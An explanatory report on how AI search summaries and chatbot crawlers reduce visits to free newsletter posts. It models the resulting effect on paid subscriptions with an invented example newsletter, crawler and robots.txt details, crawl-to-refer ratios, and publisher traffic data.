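# How AI answers that replace visits affect paid newsletters and subscription publishing

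## How free posts turn readers into paying subscribers

A paid newsletter is sent mainly by email and earns money from its readers' subscriptions. Often a single writer produces it on a platform such as Substack or beehiiv, which sends the emails and handles the payments. Newspapers and magazines sell subscriptions to their websites in much the same way. Most of these publications offer some free posts, which new readers often find through a search engine. A few of those readers leave an email address and later pay.

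This model depends on people visiting the free posts. Search features and chatbots now use those posts to write answers, and people who already have an answer have less reason to open the page with the sign-up form. Publishers, analysts and technology companies disagree about how much this hurts subscriptions, and much of their disagreement is about how much the lost visits were worth.

### From a search result to a cancellation

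A reader might search Google for an explanation of a new tax rule and click on a newsletter's post about it. The post is a free preview, which is all or the opening part of a post that anyone can read without paying and that the writer hopes will win subscribers. If she enters her email address in the form on the page, she joins the free list, the people who receive the free posts by email. Most visitors close the tab without signing up, and the writer cannot reach them again.

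Once a reader joins the email list, the newsletter can reach her without a search engine. Substack advises writers to make their first pitch in the welcome email by explaining why free readers should consider paying. Later emails repeat the pitch in headers, footers and anniversary posts. Some include the opening of a paid post, with the rest behind a paywall. MediaPost's *Subscription Conversions Depend on Device, Other Factors* gives 2022 figures from Piano, which sells subscription software to publishers. Many people paid within 24 hours of registering, but over 40% did so only after the first month.

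Scire, writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab, reported that 0.22% of anonymous visitors in Piano's data became paying subscribers, compared with 9.88% of registered users. Digiday, in an article that Piano sponsored, put the ratio between the two rates at 30 to 1 for the British newspaper the i Paper. Neither comparison measures the effect of registering, because people who register were keener to begin with and some of them would have paid anyway.

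If the reader pays, her subscription renews automatically until she cancels or her card fails. The share of paying subscribers who leave in a month is called churn. Publishers try to reduce it, and Substack runs a tool that may offer a discount to a reader who is about to cancel.

### Why publishers give writing away

Readers cannot judge a piece of writing until they have read it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Newsletters avoid this problem by selling future posts. Substack tells its authors that subscribers pay for "ongoing access to a writer", and a free post shows readers what to expect from that access.

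Writers differ widely in how much they publish free, as Substack's examples from its own platform show. Judd Legum keeps the investigative newsletter Popular Information entirely free and asks readers to support it as a cause. Lenny Rachitsky, whose newsletter helps people do their jobs better, sends free readers one post a month and paying subscribers one a week. Paying subscribers also get a private chat group, which many of them call the best part of the subscription. Doomberg, which covers energy and finance, published everything free until it had built an email list, then put everything behind a paywall. Substack finds that charging for every post works best in fields like investing and business, where subscribers use the information at work and their employers may reimburse them.

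A free post takes time to write and leaves less that only subscribers can read, and the publisher cannot take it back once other people or machines have copied or summarised it. The newsletters with the best conversion rates have a paid tier that readers "can't get anywhere else", according to a beehiiv report on more than 2,500 newsletters, summarised by Tobitt (2026) in *Newsletter market in 2026*. But Simon Owens, in *The New York Times finally understands the value of a personal brand*, describes a paid newsletter whose conversion rate rose considerably after it moved extra material into its free edition. This single case suggests that some newsletters lock up so much that strangers can't see what they would be paying for.

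### Solo newsletters, large publishers and advertising

In *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take*, Gage told Asplund that about 2,000 of Technically's 49,000 subscribers paid, at $8 a month or $80 a year. Substack kept a tenth of that revenue. Gage published every two weeks on subjects that date slowly. An explanation of APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) was as useful to readers after three years as when it appeared. Old posts like that rank in search results and can keep bringing in new readers for years.

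A large subscription publisher has far more visitors and far more systems for selling subscriptions. Silberman's *Benchmark update* reports that Piano's clients usually offer the first month of a monthly plan for $1, and that about 70% of new subscribers choose a monthly plan over an annual one. Renewals make up 85 to 90% of subscription transactions in any month, so most of a month's income comes from existing subscribers, whose prices the publisher can raise. The income also comes from a narrow group of readers. Piano's *Back to Basics* puts revenue at $25.52 per thousand highly engaged visitors and $0.23 per thousand people who came once.

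A site funded by advertising earns a little from every page view, whether or not the reader returns. This gives it a reason to offer barely enough to keep people looking at ads, a complaint Seth's Blog makes in *And now, a word from our sponsor* (2025). When such a site loses a visit, it loses the income immediately, whereas a subscription site loses a small chance of a long run of payments, which doesn't show up in its accounts. Agarwal and Sen, who study the effect of Google's AI summaries on publishers, add that a visit can bring data about readers, brand recognition and a direct relationship with the reader, so the revenue from one page view understates the visit's value.

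### The formulas

New payers in a month come from multiplying along the reader's path. The calculation runs separately for each channel (search, social media, recommendations from other newsletters and so on), and the results add up:

**new payers per month = sum over channels of (visits × sign-up rate × paid conversion rate)**

The sign-up rate is the share of visitors who join the free list, and the paid conversion rate is the share of people on that list who become paying subscribers. Each channel needs its own rates because channels bring in different kinds of readers. Gage, for example, found that most of the readers who came through Substack's recommendation feature neither read the newsletter nor paid.

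Each month the newsletter keeps its existing payers, minus churn, and adds the new ones. The total stops moving when the number who leave equals the number who arrive, which gives:

**steady number of payers = new payers per month ÷ monthly churn**

If monthly churn stays constant, the average payer stays for 1 ÷ churn months. Multiplying that by the monthly price gives the payer's lifetime value, the total they pay before leaving.

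### The example newsletter

An invented newsletter makes it possible to compare different effects in dollars. Its first six numbers are assumptions, and the rest follow from them.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per month | 40,000 | assumption |
| Share of visits from Google search | half | assumption |
| Sign-up rate | 2.5% | assumption |
| Paid conversion rate | 4% | assumption |
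| Monthly churn | 4% | assumption |
| Price | $80 a year | assumption |
| Sign-ups per month | 1,000 | 40,000 × 2.5% |
| New payers per month | 40 | 1,000 × 4% |
| Steady number of payers | 1,000 | 40 ÷ 4% |
| Yearly revenue | $80,000 | 1,000 × $80 |
| Average stay of a payer | 25 months | 1 ÷ 4% |
| Value of a payer | about $167 | 25 months at $6.67 |
| Value of a sign-up | about $6.67 | 4% of $167 |
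| Value of a search visit | about 17 cents | 2.5% of $6.67 |

The baseline applies the same rates to every channel, so search supplies 20 of the 40 new payers. The revenue is before fees. Substack's 10% cut would leave $72,000, and card fees would reduce that further. The 17 cents is an average across visits. Out of 1,000 people who arrive from Google, 25 sign up, one eventually pays about $167, and the other 999 pay nothing.

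The newsletter also approaches its steady state slowly. Starting from zero, it would have about 390 paying subscribers after one year and 625 after two, closing half of the remaining gap to the steady state every 17 months. Declines are just as slow, because most existing subscribers are still paying months after fewer new ones start to come in. Revenue can therefore look healthy long after sign-ups have dropped.

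### How the assumptions compare with real newsletters

The beehiiv report gives a median subscription price of $10 a month or $100 a year, unchanged since 2024 and about the same for small and large lists. Prices vary more by subject. *What paid newsletter economics reveal about subscriber value* (Price, 2026) lists medians from $7 a month for travel to $27 for investing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Substack* that the platform has 5 million paid subscriptions, for which readers pay about $450 million a year, or roughly $90 per subscription.

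The example's churn rate is optimistic, because a 25-month stay is longer than the typical stay in any category of the beehiiv report. The longest, for food and drink, is almost 20 months. News newsletters lose 5.47% of their payers a month, and newsletters about AI lose 13.33%. Sacra estimates that the typical Substack newsletter loses about half its paid subscriptions in a year, which works out at 5.6% a month. At the news rate, the example's 40 new payers a month would sustain about 730 payers and $58,500 a year. The example's annual billing makes a long stay more plausible, since annual subscribers in Piano's *Subscription Performance Benchmarks 2024* stayed at nearly twice the rate of monthly ones after the first year. The example's value per payer, $167, is well inside the range that Price gives, from $83 for newsletters about community to $230 for investing.

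Paid conversion is harder to check because published figures mix two quantities. The example's 4% is the share of new sign-ups who ever pay. Tobitt reports that the median newsletter on beehiiv has 0.62% of its subscribers paying, but that is a share of everyone on the list at one moment, including people who joined last week and people who paid once and stopped. That share falls as a list ages, even if the share of new sign-ups who ever pay stays the same. If nobody left the example's free list, about 3% of it would be paying after one year and 1.5% after five.

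That closes only part of the gap. A two-year-old newsletter with the example's churn and 0.62% of its list paying would be converting just under 1% of its sign-ups. A newsletter at 4% is therefore doing much better than the beehiiv median, but it is still far from the best. In the top tenth of investing newsletters on beehiiv, 18.69% of subscribers pay.

Substack tells writers that 5 to 10% of free subscribers become paying subscribers. It takes a cut of every payment, and its guidance has been too high before. Owens recounted in *What's a realistic conversion rate for paid newsletters?* (2021) that the technology journalist Casey Newton started a paid newsletter with 24,000 existing readers and expected the 10% Substack had suggested, but got closer to 5%.

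Even a very large free list can bring in barely enough subscription revenue to support a small staff. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, had more than 290,000 readers in August 2026. When it had 273,000, a commenter guessed that 1% of them paid the full $79 a year, for a total of about $215,000. Lee replied in the newsletter's comments that fewer than 1% pay, many of them at a discount. The total is therefore below $215,000 and has to cover two salaries, which is why the newsletter began to test advertising. Its list had grown by about 100,000 since March, so many readers had barely had time to consider paying.

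The sign-up rate varies the most. Owens, in *Do AI chatbots send higher quality traffic to publishers?*, found in July 2025 that 2.5% of the visitors Google sent to the newsletter's site joined the free list, the same rate as in the example. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* measured 0.15% for search visitors across more than 1,200 publisher and news sites. Newsletters' pages exist largely to collect email addresses, unlike many news sites' pages, which probably explains much of the difference. At 0.15%, a search visit to the example newsletter would be worth one cent.

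These errors multiply. With 1% paid conversion and the churn of a news newsletter, 40,000 visits a month would support about 180 paying subscribers and bring in less than $15,000 a year. The example is a successful newsletter, so its dollar figures are high for a typical one. Percentage changes are more reliable. If sign-ups fall by a tenth and the other rates hold, the number of paying subscribers eventually settles a tenth lower, whatever the conversion rate or price.

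The percentages depend on the share of visits that come from search, and the example's half is high. Google accounted for 24% of publishers' traffic in Piano's 2024 benchmarks. When Understanding AI surveyed its readers in March 2026, nearly half of the more than 1,000 respondents had found it through a Substack recommendation and another 15% through Twitter and LinkedIn, while search was one of the small sources. A newsletter like that has much less to lose from a change in Google's results page than the one in the example.

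## How AI systems read free posts and answer without a visit

Newsletters lose visits to AI in much the same way, whatever share of their audience comes from search. Software copies a free post, either in advance or when someone asks a question. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, then writes an answer from the copy.

### From a free post to an answer

A program called a crawler automatically requests a web page much as a browser does, saves the text and follows the links to find more pages. The company that runs the crawler then builds an index, a stored copy of the pages organised for fast searching. Many indexes split each page into passages and store a list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning. A passage about levies on second homes can then match a question about property tax, even if they share no words.

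When someone asks a question, the system searches the index, often with several rewordings of the question, and picks the passages that fit best. The model receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The system may also link to the pages it used, but most readers don't click the links. When someone does click through to the newsletter, the visit is called a referral because it comes from a link on another service.

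A chatbot can also answer from its training, without looking anything up. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text, without recording what each page contributed. These answers usually have no links, and writers can't find out whether their posts helped produce them.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, rely on retrieval. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Trending searches aren't a fair sample of everything people look up, so the overall rate may differ in ordinary use. More important for newsletters, Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. Posts that explain something, like Gage's guide to APIs, answer questions of this kind, so they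 are probably among the most exposed.

Nearly 30% of the sites that the Overviews cited were not on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. A newsletter that ranks poorly can therefore be cited, although the answer beside the link may not match the post. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. They found that 4.1% conflicted with the source and another 7.0% had no support in the text they could retrieve, though text that their software failed to collect may have supported some of these. Such errors can damage a writer's reputation, but accurate summaries probably prevent more visits.

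### What each crawler collects pages for

AI companies fetch pages to train models, to build search indexes and to answer users' questions as they are asked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run a separate crawler for each purpose. Perplexity, whose main product is an answer engine, has one crawler for its index and another for live requests. Google and Microsoft each use one main crawler for several purposes.

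| Purpose | Main crawlers | Can a visit follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | Rarely, because answers from training usually have no links |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), Claude-SearchBot (Anthropic), PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | Yes, if the answer links to the page |
| Fetching a page for one user | ChatGPT-User (OpenAI), Claude-User (Anthropic), Perplexity-User (Perplexity) | Yes, if the answer links to the page |
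| Ordinary search and AI features together | Googlebot (Google), Bingbot (Microsoft) | Yes, from the ordinary results or from links in an AI answer |

A live fetch is the clearest case of software taking the place of a reader, because a program opens the page for someone who wants the information at that moment. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) reports that live fetches by ChatGPT-User made up 14.9% of AI crawler requests to news and publishing sites in the first week of August 2025, compared with 17.4% for GPTBot. Across all kinds of site that summer, live fetches made up less than 5% of AI crawler requests.

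Cloudflare, whose network is used by more than a fifth of all websites, publishes the most widely quoted data on crawling. It also sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits when publishers worry about them. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data to split AI crawling by purpose. From July to September 2026, 47.6% of requests were for training, 38.9% came from mixed-purpose crawlers, 8.3% were for search and 3.7% were live fetches. The share for search, which supplies answers with links, rose from 2.6% in January to 10.5% in September.

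The exact shares are less reliable than the trend. Cloudflare has relabelled the series twice since July, and the search share for August 2026 dropped from 16.5% to 8.4% between two downloads. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) estimated that training accounts for about 80% of AI crawling, but it looked at AI-only crawlers and left out Googlebot, so its figure isn't comparable with the newer ones.

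A crawler's name alone doesn't show how the company will use the page. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

### How robots.txt works

A site's owner states the rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on the site. Each entry names a crawler and lists the pages it may or may not fetch. Companies that honour the file have their crawlers check it before fetching anything else.

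Because robots.txt rules name individual crawlers, a publisher can block GPTBot to keep its posts out of OpenAI's training data but allow OAI-SearchBot so that ChatGPT's search can still find and link to them. A publisher that blocks only GPTBot may wrongly assume that it has blocked all of OpenAI's crawlers. About 13% of the 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* (2026). Each subdomain needs its own file, so a newspaper's rules don't automatically cover a newsletter it hosts on a separate subdomain. Newsletter platforms often control the file, and writers can change only the settings the platform offers.

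A robots.txt file cannot block a request. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording in its documentation that had applied robots.txt rules to ChatGPT-User, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land. One argument for treating these live fetches differently is that a person has asked for the page, much as if they had opened it in a browser. But a browser visit would have shown that person the publisher's sign-up form.

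Some crawlers fetch pages that a site has disallowed. PPC Land cites TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, which found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses. It also reports that Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of running an undeclared crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes declared crawlers as the visible layer, with a much larger grey area beside them. To keep text from all crawlers, a publisher therefore has to withhold it from anyone who hasn't logged in, as specification.website also advises.

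### Why Google is a special case

Googlebot gathers pages for both Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews, so a newsletter that blocks it also loses its place in the ordinary results. Google has a separate robots.txt name, Google-Extended, for refusing some AI uses, but this doesn't remove a page from AI Overviews. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* announced a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and stay in search. Refusing training alone doesn't keep a post out of an Overview, because the Overview draws on the search index when someone searches.

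The example newsletter shows why few publishers would give up Google. Half of its new paying subscribers come from search, so blocking Googlebot would eventually cost it $40,000 a year. If it stayed in search and AI Overviews took a third of its search visits, it would lose about $13,300 a year. The newsletter is better off staying, even though Google uses its posts in the answers that reduce its visits.

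Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google accounts for about 88% of referral traffic on Cloudflare's network, so most publishers that depend on search face a similar choice. They estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies because site owners can't easily separate its search crawling from its AI crawling. When Googlebot fetches a post, the newsletter's records don't show whether Google will use it for a link, an AI answer or both. Microsoft also uses one crawler for search and AI, but Bing sends far fewer visits, so a publisher risks much less by refusing it.

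### What a crawler receives from a partly free post

Suppose the example newsletter publishes a 1,500-word post about the tax rule and makes the first 300 words free. The free part explains who the rule affects and when it starts. The paid part explains what a small business should do about it.

If the paywall runs on the newsletter's server, the server checks for a subscriber's login before it sends the post. Anyone without a login, including a crawler, receives only the headline, the 300 words and the sign-up form. An answer engine can use that text to tell someone when the rule takes effect, but it has to get the advice for small businesses from somewhere else. A registration wall, which asks for an email address instead of payment, can work the same way.

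Other paywalls operate in the browser. The server sends all 1,500 words to everyone, and a script hides the paid part from people who haven't subscribed. Publishers have used this design because it is easy to add to an existing site and suits metered paywalls, which allow each reader a few free articles a month. But a crawler that saves the page as it arrives, without running the script, may collect the whole post.

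Some publishers with server-side paywalls let search engines read the full post, because the details people search for are often in the paid part. If Google indexes that part, the newsletter can appear in a search for advice on the tax rule, and a reader who clicks reaches the paywall with a clear reason to subscribe. Google allows this if the publisher marks the paid section in the page's code, which distinguishes it from the banned practice of showing crawlers one page and people another. Careful publishers also check that requests for the full text really come from the search company's network.

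Publishers began giving search crawlers the full text of paid articles when a search engine would show only a sentence or two and a link. Google now uses the same crawler for search and AI Overviews, so that text could also be used in AI answers. Publishers who want the extra search visits have to weigh them against the risk that paid material ends up in a free summary.

A strict server-side paywall doesn't protect the free opening, where writers often put their most useful point to persuade strangers to read on. If the opening answers the reader's question, it works well as a sample, but an answer engine can also use it to answer that question without a visit. Holding the answer back gives the engine less to use, though it may also persuade fewer people to subscribe.

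### The crawl-to-refer ratio

Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. One attempt to measure that exchange is the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit the company sends back.

Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* how Cloudflare calculates a company's ratio of crawls to referrals. Cloudflare counts the web page requests from all of the company's crawlers, leaving out files such as images, and divides that by the number of page requests whose Referer header contains the address of one of the company's sites. The Referer header is a line in a browser's request that names the page the reader came from.

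Suppose a chatbot company's crawlers fetch 6,000 pages from the example newsletter in a month, and 12 readers arrive with the chatbot's address as their source. The ratio of pages fetched to readers is 500 to 1. If these readers subscribe at the same rate as search visitors, their 12 visits are worth about $2.

Cloudflare publishes current ratios on Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* page. The 2025 figures below come from Cloudflare's analysis. The 2026 figures come from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* by SEOmator, a search-software vendor that downloaded Cloudflare's monthly data for the report.

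| Company | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In early April 2026, OpenAI's ratio was 993 and Anthropic's was 8,800, down from almost 287,000 in January 2025. Cloudflare suggests that Anthropic's ratio fell during 2025 because Claude gained web search and began showing users clickable links. SEOmator gives a similar explanation for 2026. In SEOmator's figures, ClaudeBot's share of all crawler traffic also dropped from 19.5% in July to 11.8% in October, so reduced crawling may explain part of the more recent fall.

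Perplexity's ratio of crawls to visits rose because its crawling grew much faster than the visits it sent. PerplexityBot made 0.18% of AI crawler requests in June and 2.57% in October. A newsletter's ratio could have risen sharply even if Perplexity sent it the same number of readers throughout the year.

Google's ratio can move for the same reason. It rose from 3.8 in January 2025 to 22.5 in April, then fell to 5.4 in July. Belson and Rhea linked a 19% fall in one week of June to a drop in Googlebot's crawling. The ratio's stability in 2026 doesn't show that publishers kept their visits, because it stays the same if crawling and visits fall together.

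These averages also cover every kind of site. Cloudflare reported that in the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's ratio was nearly 50,000 across all sites but 2,500 for news and publishing. OpenAI's was 887 overall and 152 for news and publishing, and Perplexity's was 118 and 33. The publishing figures are the better guide for a newsletter, but the all-site figures are quoted more often. Forrester (2026), in *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers*, found that published values of this metric differed by a factor of 30, though no one had lied. A ratio can support an argument only if it comes with at least a date and a type of site.

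### What the ratio leaves out

The count does not include visits from apps. Claude's app sends no Referer header, and Belson and Rhea believe other companies' apps don't either. They acknowledge that this may make the ratios too high, by an unknown amount.

Website visits can also lose their source labels. ChatGPT adds a separate tag to the links it shows, which let SEOmator detect this loss on its own site in October 2026. In mid-September about half of the tagged visits also carried a Referer header naming ChatGPT, but within weeks almost none did. Yet visits from ChatGPT to the site grew by 48% from September to October. Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995 as the labels disappeared. Data from one site can't establish why this happened or whether it affected every version of ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that most of OpenAI's apparent decline in October came from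 lost labels. A newsletter that identifies ChatGPT readers by the Referer header alone would undercount them for the same reason.

The count of pages has problems too. Conroy estimates in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the crawling by legitimate bots fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Those requests use the publisher's bandwidth but give the AI company no new writing. The count also includes pages fetched by training crawlers, which aren't meant to send visitors, so a company that crawls heavily for training will have a high ratio even if its search product links to publishers often.

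Adjusting for these problems can greatly lower the example newsletter's ratio, even though its readers and income stay the same. Suppose 3,000 of the 6,000 fetches were for training. Excluding them lowers the ratio from 500 to 250. If another 12 readers came from the chatbot's app without a label, the ratio falls to 125. If half of the remaining fetches were repeats of unchanged pages, excluding those lowers it to about 63.

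PPC Land treats published ratios as upper limits because some visits are missing from the count. The ratios are upper limits only if the crawling count is complete, and undeclared crawlers make that count too low. Ratios from different dashboards also can't be safely compared. A newer Cloudflare product for individual sites identifies visits by tags in the link instead of the Referer header, and Microsoft's Clarity analytics software has its own version of the metric.

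Even a perfect count of crawls and visits would not show how often AI answers used a post. Conroy points out that a crawler might fetch a page once for thousands of answers to cite, or fetch a page repeatedly without any answer using it. Live fetches come closer to counting the readers a newsletter missed. If 500 of the example's 6,000 fetches were live and each replaced one visit, the lost visits would be worth about $83 that month. That estimate is too high if one question triggers several fetches or if some of those people would never have visited. It is too low if the chatbot also answered questions from its stored index, because those answers do not appear in the newsletter's records.

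## The case that AI answers are closing the route to paid subscriptions

Some publishers and technology executives think these missed visits will end the free-to-paid model, because writers will have little reason to publish free posts that strangers no longer open. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, makes the best-known version of this argument. Yahoo's chief executive Jim Lanzone, the Daily Mail's publisher DMG Media, and the publishers' trade association Digital Content Next also share the concern.

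### The argument

Prince starts from an old bargain, described in Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025). Google copied publishers' pages and sent back visitors who might see ads or buy subscriptions. Newsletter writers offered free previews, rather than money, in exchange for being discovered. Abu-Fadel's *Yahoo CEO calls AI search an ‘existential issue’ for publishers* (2026) reports that Lanzone called the same arrangement a "social contract" at a New York conference.

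Answer engines are search features or chatbots that write answers from web pages. They still use a post's preview, but readers get their answer without visiting the post, so the writer gets fewer sign-ups for the same work. In an interview quoted in IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content*, Cloudflare CEO Matthew Prince said that people who never visit a site won't buy its subscriptions.

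Writers who get less back from free posts will then publish fewer of them. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Prince told an interviewer that it is unclear why anyone would create content without subscriptions, ads or even the pleasure of being read. DMG Media's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, a 2026 submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), predicts a slower decline, in which publishers without adequate payment shift to cheaper material and quality falls over time.

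The example newsletter shows when a writer might stop publishing free posts. Suppose a post takes a day that the writer values at $300, and 2,000 people find it through search before it goes out of date. At about 17 cents a visit, the post earns about $333. If AI answers take 60% of those visits, it earns about $133, which is less than the day's work is worth. A post that also reaches readers through recommendations or social media might still be worthwhile, so the argument is strongest for writing that people find mainly through search.

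Publishers already plan to produce less of that writing. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries in late 2025. Those planning to cut back on service journalism, such as practical advice, outnumbered those planning to expand it by 42 percentage points. For evergreen articles, which stay useful for years, the gap was 32 points. Many expected chatbots to turn such material into a commodity. These figures cover what publishers plan to produce, not what they plan to put behind a paywall, but producing fewer of these articles gives new readers fewer ways to discover a publication.

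Like Cloudflare, others making this argument have something to gain from it. DMG wants Google to pay for its articles, and Yahoo launched an AI search product in January 2026 that it promotes as a better source of links. Some of their numbers are also weak. Yahoo's Lanzone cited traffic falls of 60% to 70% without naming a publisher or a period. Cloudflare's Prince wrote in July 2025 that getting traffic from Anthropic was 30,000 times harder than it had once been from Google. That figure appears to rest on Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred, which has fallen sharply since then.

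### Planning for "Google Zero"

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, coined the phrase "Google Zero" for the point when Google stops sending visitors to other sites. Google has long justified its use of news by pointing to the visits it sends back. DMG Media's *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, an earlier submission from 2025, argues that without those visits Google could no longer defend this exchange and would have to pay for news in cash.

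Publishers that already depend on subscriptions are preparing too. *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’* (Guaglione, 2025) describes the newspaper's plans. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said Google was becoming an "answer engine" and publishers needed new strategies, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025).

Few publishers expect search traffic to reach zero soon. The media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey expected it to fall by 43% on average over three years, and about a fifth of them expected to lose more than 75%. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight leading British publishers, which projects that their Google search traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) reports a 34% fall in a year, which leaves about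 two-thirds of the visits, although it also says that Google has "basically stopped" sending people to websites.

DMG also warns that publishers could lose visits from readers who already know them. Many of these readers reach a site by typing its name into Google, where the ordinary results page shows that day's stories. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, DMG found a summary of the Daily Mail's history, which gave a regular reader no reason to click. A newsletter could lose people in the same way when they search for it after a friend recommends it. Google has since made the links in its AI features more prominent, but it hasn't shown that this brings publishers more visits.

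### How far search traffic has fallen

Google search traffic to 2,576 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% at the 797 American sites among them. The widely reported 33% fall comes from Chartbeat, which measures readership on its clients' websites, and the Reuters Institute published the figures in its trends report.

November 2024 was an unusually high starting point, probably in part because of the US presidential election that month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, adds that search referrals were down only 21% since May 2023, so they must have risen by about 18% between then and November 2024.

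Newer figures avoid the problem and are worse for publishers. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat data in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That was twice the previous year's fall. If the earlier fall was 20%, these publishers lost just over half of their Google referrals in two years.

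A separate Chartbeat measure also suggests a decline in search traffic. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 21% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2025 and 12% a year later, while overall traffic held steady. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) cautions that a smaller share doesn't by itself mean fewer page views from search, since other sources may have grown. But if total traffic stayed level, the change in share implies that page views from search fell by about 43%, close to the 40% fall in the referral data.

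*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that US traffic to top news sites, from all sources, fell from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the number of sites as roughly 100. Neither article says whether the visits are daily or monthly. A monthly total of 47.6 million would mean fewer than half a million visits per site, which is far too low for leading news sites, so the figure is more likely to be a daily total or an average per site. The fall is 30% either way, though it too is measured from the election month.

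Similarweb and Chartbeat disagree about total traffic. Chartbeat found that average weekly page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, and publishers' overall traffic held up in 2026. Abu-Fadel also cites an analysis of a different Similarweb dataset, in which total visits to the 50 largest US news sites fell by 37% from July 2024 and search visits by 42%. Visits from other sources must also have dropped heavily for the total to fall that far, and AI answers in search can't directly account for those losses.

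Visits from chatbots replace very little of the lost search traffic. Generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to those 50 sites. Michelle Manafy, Digital Content Next's editorial director, wrote in October 2026 that AI referrals "remain far too small to replace" the lost clicks, according to *AI Search Is Costing Publishers Traffic and Revenue, Newsletter Warns* (2026). Google traffic to 19 of the association's members fell by between 1% and 25% in May and June 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

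### DMG's 89% figure

DMG's most quoted number, an 89% lower click-through rate, compares two kinds of Google results page in June and July 2025. It does not measure a fall in traffic. On desktop computers in Britain, the click-through rate was 25.23% when the page had no AI Overview and DMG ranked in the top ten, and 2.79% when the page had an Overview and a visible Daily Mail link. On mobile phones, the rate was 87% lower.

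The effect on DMG's total traffic depends on how often Overviews appear. They appeared for nearly 14% of the search terms DMG tracked in Britain. If every term had brought in the same traffic, an 89% loss on those terms would have cut search visits by about 12%. That estimate may be too high, because searches with an Overview differ from those without one, and people may click less on some kinds of question whether or not an Overview appears.

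A newsletter that explains things could lose much more, because Overviews appear far more often on searches phrased as questions. It would lose about 58% of its search visits if all its search readers arrived through such searches, Overviews appeared at the 64.7% rate Xu and colleagues found, and DMG's gap applied.

CJR cites Similarweb data showing that zero-click searches, which end without a click on any link, rose from 56% to nearly 69% of news searches in the year after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. The share that led to a click therefore fell from 44% to about 31%, a drop of roughly 30%.

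### Larger losses at small publishers

Most newsletters are small, and small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% at larger sites. The example newsletter gets about 1,300 visits a day, which puts it near the bottom of the smallest group. Many real newsletters would be too small to be in the data.

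Half of the example's visits come from search, and the table applies each fall to that half. This assumes that sign-ups from search fall in proportion to those visits and nothing else changes.

| Fall in search traffic | Publishers and period | Source | Steady number of payers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Example newsletter | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| 22% | Large publishers, two years | Axios | 890 | $71,200 |
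| 33% | News sites worldwide, November 2024 to November 2025 | Reuters Institute | 835 | $66,800 |
| 40% | Hundreds of publishers, July 2025 to July 2026 | Abu-Fadel | 800 | $64,000 |
| 47% | Medium publishers, two years | Axios | 765 | $61,200 |
| 60% | Small publishers, two years | Axios | 700 | $56,000 |
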